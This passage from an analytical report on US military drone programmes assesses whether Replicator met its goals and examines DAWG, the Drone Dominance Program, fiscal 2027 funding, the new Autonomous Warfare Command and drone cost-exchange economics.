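In November 2023 Hicks told reporters that Replicator would succeed if the Pentagon fielded thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In August 2024 she said the Pentagon was on track to do so by the end of August 2025, according to Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*.

The best public evidence on the outcome comes from T.S. Allen, an Army officer who directed Replicator's first round at the DIU. He told the Brookings panel that when he left, the Pentagon had delivered hundreds of drones to the forces and had thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman date his departure to June 2025, about 22 months after the launch. Even if "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000, companies would have had to deliver more drones in the last two months or so than in the previous thirteen. Accelerating production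 might have allowed that, and Haley and colleagues report that the DIU still described the programme as on track in August. It seems more likely that Replicator missed its deadline. Allen called the result "sort of mission accomplished", but he was counting drones on contract, while Hicks's target was for drones in the field.

The people who ran the programme also described its weaknesses. Kumar said that some of the newer systems had not achieved everything they needed to in two years. She said that American drones still cost around $150,000 to $200,000, when the aim should be $10,000 to $50,000. Allen recalled a brigade commander who praised his new Switchblades and reconnaissance drones as among his most lethal weapons, and whose staff then spent an hour listing what needed fixing. He thought that, on land, the Pentagon probably needs about ten times what Replicator delivered.

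Integration was harder than expected. Kumar admitted that she had first concentrated on getting more machines, then found that the real difficulty was software. The team spent about six months just gathering the relevant data, though the CDAO had been working on the Pentagon's data since 2022. Controlling more than about 30 drones together is much more complex, Kumar said, and in August 2025 the United States could not yet do it. Clark had correctly warned in 2023 that integration would be the biggest challenge and that the services were poorly placed to handle it.

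In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the programme had fallen behind and that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) had taken it over. Hicks and Sherman reply that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025. They say they cannot tell whether it later met its goal or, if not, why, but they mention that wind and wildfires in California interrupted AeroVironment's production early in 2025.

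Hicks and Sherman argue more broadly that Replicator's approach outlived its deadline. They cite Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, who said in December 2025 that Replicator was "very much alive", and they estimate that the 2025 budget law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems it had bought. Spending on drones has grown, but it is hard to know how much of the growth to credit to Replicator, because the war in Ukraine was also showing the value of drones. Hicks launched the initiative and Sherman helped to write the speeches, so both have an obvious interest in its reputation. They are also among the few people who can describe how it began, and they are more cautious than Allen about what it delivered.

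Outsiders cannot reach a firmer verdict or apply the test that Hicks set, because the Pentagon has not released a full list of systems, their quantities or how it plans to use them. Hicks wanted China to know that the drones were coming without learning enough to prepare for them. Chinese state television showed a hologram of her beside a newsreader, which proves that Beijing was watching but not that the programme deterred anyone.

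### Replicator as an offset

The advantage that Replicator set out to counter was China's numbers. They had worried Work too, but Hicks put them at the centre.

Whether her answer differed in kind depends on the cost exchange, which compares what one side spends on an attack with what the other spends to stop it or loses to it. Greenwalt thought that thousands of drones arriving at once could overwhelm defenses and be expensive for China to destroy. Clark expected China to win the exchange by putting out cheap targets of its own. Thirty drones at $333,000 each would cost about $10 million, which would be worth spending to cripple a ship full of troops but not to hit empty barges.

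Geography helps the American case, because drones defending Taiwan would only have to stop enough of the Chinese fleet to prevent an army from landing, not match the whole fleet. Hicks made a similar argument when she said that such systems could help a determined defender against a larger aggressor. Used this way, cheap drones would be a real offset. But several of the systems the Pentagon has named fit the task poorly. Small reconnaissance drones suit an Army brigade in Europe better than a war across the Pacific, and Paparo, who wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for an invader, has also warned against relying too much on short-range drones. Allen believes that Replicator's most important work was at sea, where it helped the Navy buy uncrewed boats and the software to coordinate them.

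The programme is weakest at creating a lead that China cannot copy. Hicks and Sherman themselves write that DJI, a Chinese company, had almost cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts. Greenwalt warned of this dependence on China in 2023, and in 2025 Allen said that nearly all processing of most critical minerals, which drone batteries need, took place in China and Malaysia. Kumar welcomed a new low-cost American attack drone that engineers had copied from Iran's Shahed, so in this case the United States was catching up. Software that could direct hundreds of different drones despite jamming would be harder to imitate, but Replicator had not produced it by the time Kumar spoke.

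The Pentagon quickly set up new organisations, namely the steering group and the DIU's coordinating team. It left new ways of fighting mainly to the combatant commands, and the services, which train and equip the troops, had to catch up. Allen saw a deeper obstacle in how the American forces understand their job. Ukraine has shown that masses of drones are good at denying an enemy the use of land, sea or air, but almost no one in the American forces regards denial as their main job. They expect to win superiority with ships and aircraft, and they treat drones as a useful addition.

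## The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the Autonomous Warfare Command

DAWG, a new organisation under Special Operations Command, took over Replicator's drone work from the DIU in 2025. It has operators and engineers test and modify drones together, rather than only speeding up the services' existing projects, and it concentrates on larger drones that fly farther. It also works on "orchestrator" software, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command*. This software directs many kinds of drone together, a task Replicator had struggled with.

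DAWG's director, Major General Steven Marks, told the Senate in a written statement in March 2026 that DAWG matches what commanders need with what engineers can design and factories can build (Marks, *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). He called the group a proof of concept. Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the hearing, said he expected DAWG to lead on small uncrewed boats and larger one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

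The best-known American drone of this type is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. American forces had fired it at Iran a few days before the hearing. Marks said only that he was familiar with LUCAS, so its use in combat is not evidence of what DAWG can produce. He said the Pacific would require one-way attack drones with a much longer range than those the Pentagon was designing. He left the details and any discussion of underwater drones for closed sessions, and outsiders can judge DAWG's results even less well than they can judge Replicator's.

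### The Drone Dominance Program

A separate effort, the Drone Dominance Program, buys small drones, mostly ones that a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. It grew out of an order by President Trump in June 2025 and has $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months. Its manager, Travis Metz, a former venture capitalist, planned four competitions six months apart, each with larger orders, lower prices and harder tests than the last.

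For the first competition, 25 companies brought their drones to Fort Benning in Georgia. About 100 military operators had two hours of training on each system before flying it at targets up to 10 kilometres away. They scored the drones partly on whether they would take them to war. Metz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the winners would share orders for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. He planned to buy another 50,000 or 60,000 after the second competition, in August.

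Wicker expected the programme to deliver 300,000 drones by 2027. Its $1.1 billion allows an average of about $3,700 per drone, so prices have to keep falling. Metz hoped the final price would be below $2,000. He also estimated that Ukraine would build about 500,000 drones a month in 2026, mostly of this size. At that rate, the whole American order would equal about 18 days of Ukrainian production.

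Metz said most of the drones would go to training. He acknowledged that many of the models would be useless for many missions in the Pacific because of the distances. The programme may well help American infantry catch up with Ukrainian and Russian units, but a war over Taiwan would depend much more on the kind of drone assigned to DAWG.

### The money

DAWG's budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Only about $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The rest depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority. McDougall (2026), in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, listed DAWG's money among the largest sums put at risk by relying on reconciliation, which Senator Susan Collins called a "terrible risk". *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous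 Warfare* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Inside Government Contracts, took the plans for a permanent command as a sign that the request was part of a long commitment, but gave the same warning about reconciliation.

House appropriators have not filled the gap. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for DAWG, less than the $1.4 billion it lists for the counter-drone Joint Interagency Task Force 401.

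Senate appropriators went further in November 2026. Their bill moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had wanted as one-time reconciliation money into the regular budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Drones are among the bill's priorities, but $9.4 billion of the transferred money is for Golden Dome, the planned missile shield over the United States. Another $40.6 billion pays for long-term missile contracts, most or all of which the administration had also requested as one-time money. If both sums count towards the $69 billion, about $19 billion is left for everything else. Even if DAWG received all of it, which is unlikely, that would be only about a third of what the Pentagon wanted for the group from reconciliation.

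A reconciliation bill large enough to cover the rest looks unlikely. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He thought a smaller one would have to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget.

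There is also a case for giving DAWG less money. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the Pentagon for having committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. A group used to a budget of $226 million would probably have struggled to spend $54.6 billion well. Even $1 billion would more than quadruple its budget. The committee's larger objection is that companies will not build factories because of a single payment, and this applies to drones as much as to missiles.

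### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. In the spring he had signalled plans for a smaller headquarters inside an existing combatant command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defense policy bill that would create a full combatant command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The committee's own fact sheet, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), describes the bill only as "permitting" one.

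Hegseth wants a four-star officer to lead the command, which would be responsible for a type of warfare rather than a region (Newsroom America, *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). He also wants it to have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). The armed services recruit, train and equip forces, while most combatant commands only use them. Special Operations Command already has some of these powers, including the power to buy its own specialised equipment.

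Under the plan, engineers and companies would work directly with the troops who use the drones, and front-line units would have more say over money. The military departments would create specialist careers in autonomous systems. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up its own command under the new headquarters. Vincent's accounts of the plan leave open what would happen to DAWG.

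A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader who took leave from running the DIU, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. On November 30 they sent Pentagon leaders a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained. It sets these dates:

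- December 4, 2026: guidance to the forces, and instructions to the services on careers in robotics;
- December 31, 2026: talks with Congress about the command's powers;
- January 7, 2027: nomination of the first commander;
- October 1, 2027: initial operational capability, when the command can begin work without yet having everything it needs.

West and Strasiser write that if Congress does not pass the necessary law, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". That might let the work begin, but he can delegate only powers he already has, and Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be approved by law.

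Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the command's start-up money was also supposed to come from the reconciliation bill. Its forces are uncertain too. Unless Congress enlarges the military, the services will have to take people from existing units, and they resisted Work when they feared similar cuts. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote that some of Hegseth's autumn initiatives have support in both parties, but in *Reshaping Defense* (2026) he expects all of them to "face a long process".

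### Agincourt and the cost exchange

Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, in which an outnumbered English army beat armoured French troops with what he called a new technology, the longbow. He compared the bow to cheap drones and the armour to expensive older weapons, though Vincent notes that France went on to win the war.

The longbow was already well known in 1415, as English archers had used it to beat the French at Crécy almost seventy years earlier. France found it hard to copy because good archers needed years of practice, whereas almost anyone can buy a drone and learn to fly it. The comparison therefore supports investing in skilled people more than in the weapon. The United States also owns more of the modern equivalent of armour, such as aircraft carriers and stealth aircraft, than any other country.

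West and Strasiser give the command the mission of building cheap unmanned forces "while winning the cost exchange". Whether it can do so depends heavily on the defender's weapons. An attack with 100 drones at $5,000 each, the price in the first Drone Dominance order, costs $500,000. If the defender fires one missile at each drone and a missile costs $1 million, a round figure for illustration, stopping them all costs $100 million, or 200 times as much as the attack.

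The result reverses when the defender has cheap interceptors. Metz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that armies were increasingly using small drones to bring down other drones, and that the cheapest Ukrainian attack models cost about $500. At that price, sending two interceptors at each of the 100 attackers costs $100,000, a fifth of what the attacker spent. Interceptors that are fast enough may well cost more, but the defender still spends less than the attacker as long as they cost less than $2,500 each. Lasers could be cheaper still. Senator Angus King gave a figure of $0.50 a shot, so firing ten shots at every drone would cost $500, plus the considerable price of the laser.

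A drone like LUCAS would do worse in this comparison, because flying hundreds of kilometres takes a bigger and more expensive machine. But it might also reach more valuable targets, and the comparison should include the damage it does. When the targets are valuable, cheap interceptors have to stop nearly every drone. If the defender stopped 95 of the 100 drones but each of the other five destroyed a $1 million radar, the attacker would have caused $5 million of damage for $500,000.

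China can make the same cost calculation about attacking American bases and ships. The United States still relies mainly on expensive missiles to defend them, and the Senate's bill includes $32 billion for more interceptors. To win the cost exchange, the Pentagon would need cheap defenses at least as urgently as cheap drones. At the hearing, Marks said that DAWG concentrates on attack, while Joint Interagency Task Force 401 handles defense. This division is reasonable only if the two develop their weapons together. Metz did invite the task force to try to shoot down every drone in his second competition.

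### The four questions

The command's mission does not name a rival whose advantage it would counter. Hegseth took his lessons mainly from Ukraine, and Marks's main example was Russian. Wicker wanted American factories to catch up with China's. DAWG's search for longer range most closely addresses the problem Work and Hicks set out to solve, because longer range could help American forces attack a Chinese fleet from a distance.

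Cheap long-range drones are an asymmetric answer to warships and air defenses, but a poor answer to an enemy with more drones of its own. LUCAS may have been useful against Iran, but it was a copy of an Iranian weapon, so it did not offset any Iranian strength.

The greatest weakness is that China could soon copy any American lead. Hasik had doubted that such a lead would last, and testimony at the March hearing suggested that the United States had none in small drones. Wicker said China had used subsidies and very low prices to capture more than 90% of the world market for small non-military drones, and that American models cost 5 to 25 times as much. Metz did not expect American manufacturers ever to match Chinese prices, and he said the best drones in the world were in Ukraine. Senator Jeanne Shaheen knew of only one American company that made drone motors, and Metz admitted that it was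 not yet producing them on a large scale. From August the programme was to ban Chinese motors and batteries, which makes its supplies more secure but may well raise its costs.

Hegseth and Marks reply that the advantage lies in adaptation. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars", Hegseth said, and he called for a system built to adapt quickly. Marks told the senators that having the technology matters less than organising to use it. Once an enemy learns to jam a drone's radio link, thousands of identical drones can become useless, so the side that changes its software faster may beat the side with more machines. At Fort Benning, some drones could already find their targets by themselves over the last 100 metres. Metz said companies could retrain the AI models in their drones weekly or even nightly. West, then advising the programme, thought American AI scientists could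 help the country leap ahead by 2027.

So far, however, the best examples of fast adaptation come from other countries. Shaheen had heard in Ukraine that manufacturers were revising their drones every two weeks, while Metz's competitions took place every six months. Marks's own model of good organisation was Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own drones, trains its own operators and hunts artillery and supplies behind Ukrainian lines. Russia had it in combat before the United States had announced a command. American software may still prove better, but the Pentagon has published little evidence that it is.

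Greater autonomy also worried some lawmakers. Senator Mark Kelly noted that Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not necessarily a person's approval of each target. He wanted Congress to settle the matter before the Pentagon bought many more AI-enabled drones. Senator Jack Reed warned that large numbers of autonomous systems increase the risk of miscalculation, though Metz assured him that operators supervise them at all times.

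Hegseth's plan is most ambitious about organisation. Work had a quarterly panel and Hicks had a steering group, but neither proposed a four-star command with its own budget and forces. New ways of fighting are less developed. Marks expected DAWG's operators to write the doctrine eventually and the services to train everyone else in it. The new drone careers could help develop that doctrine, even if Congress refuses to fund the rest of the plan. Officers who spend their careers with drones may also be more willing than those Allen described to treat denial as their main job.
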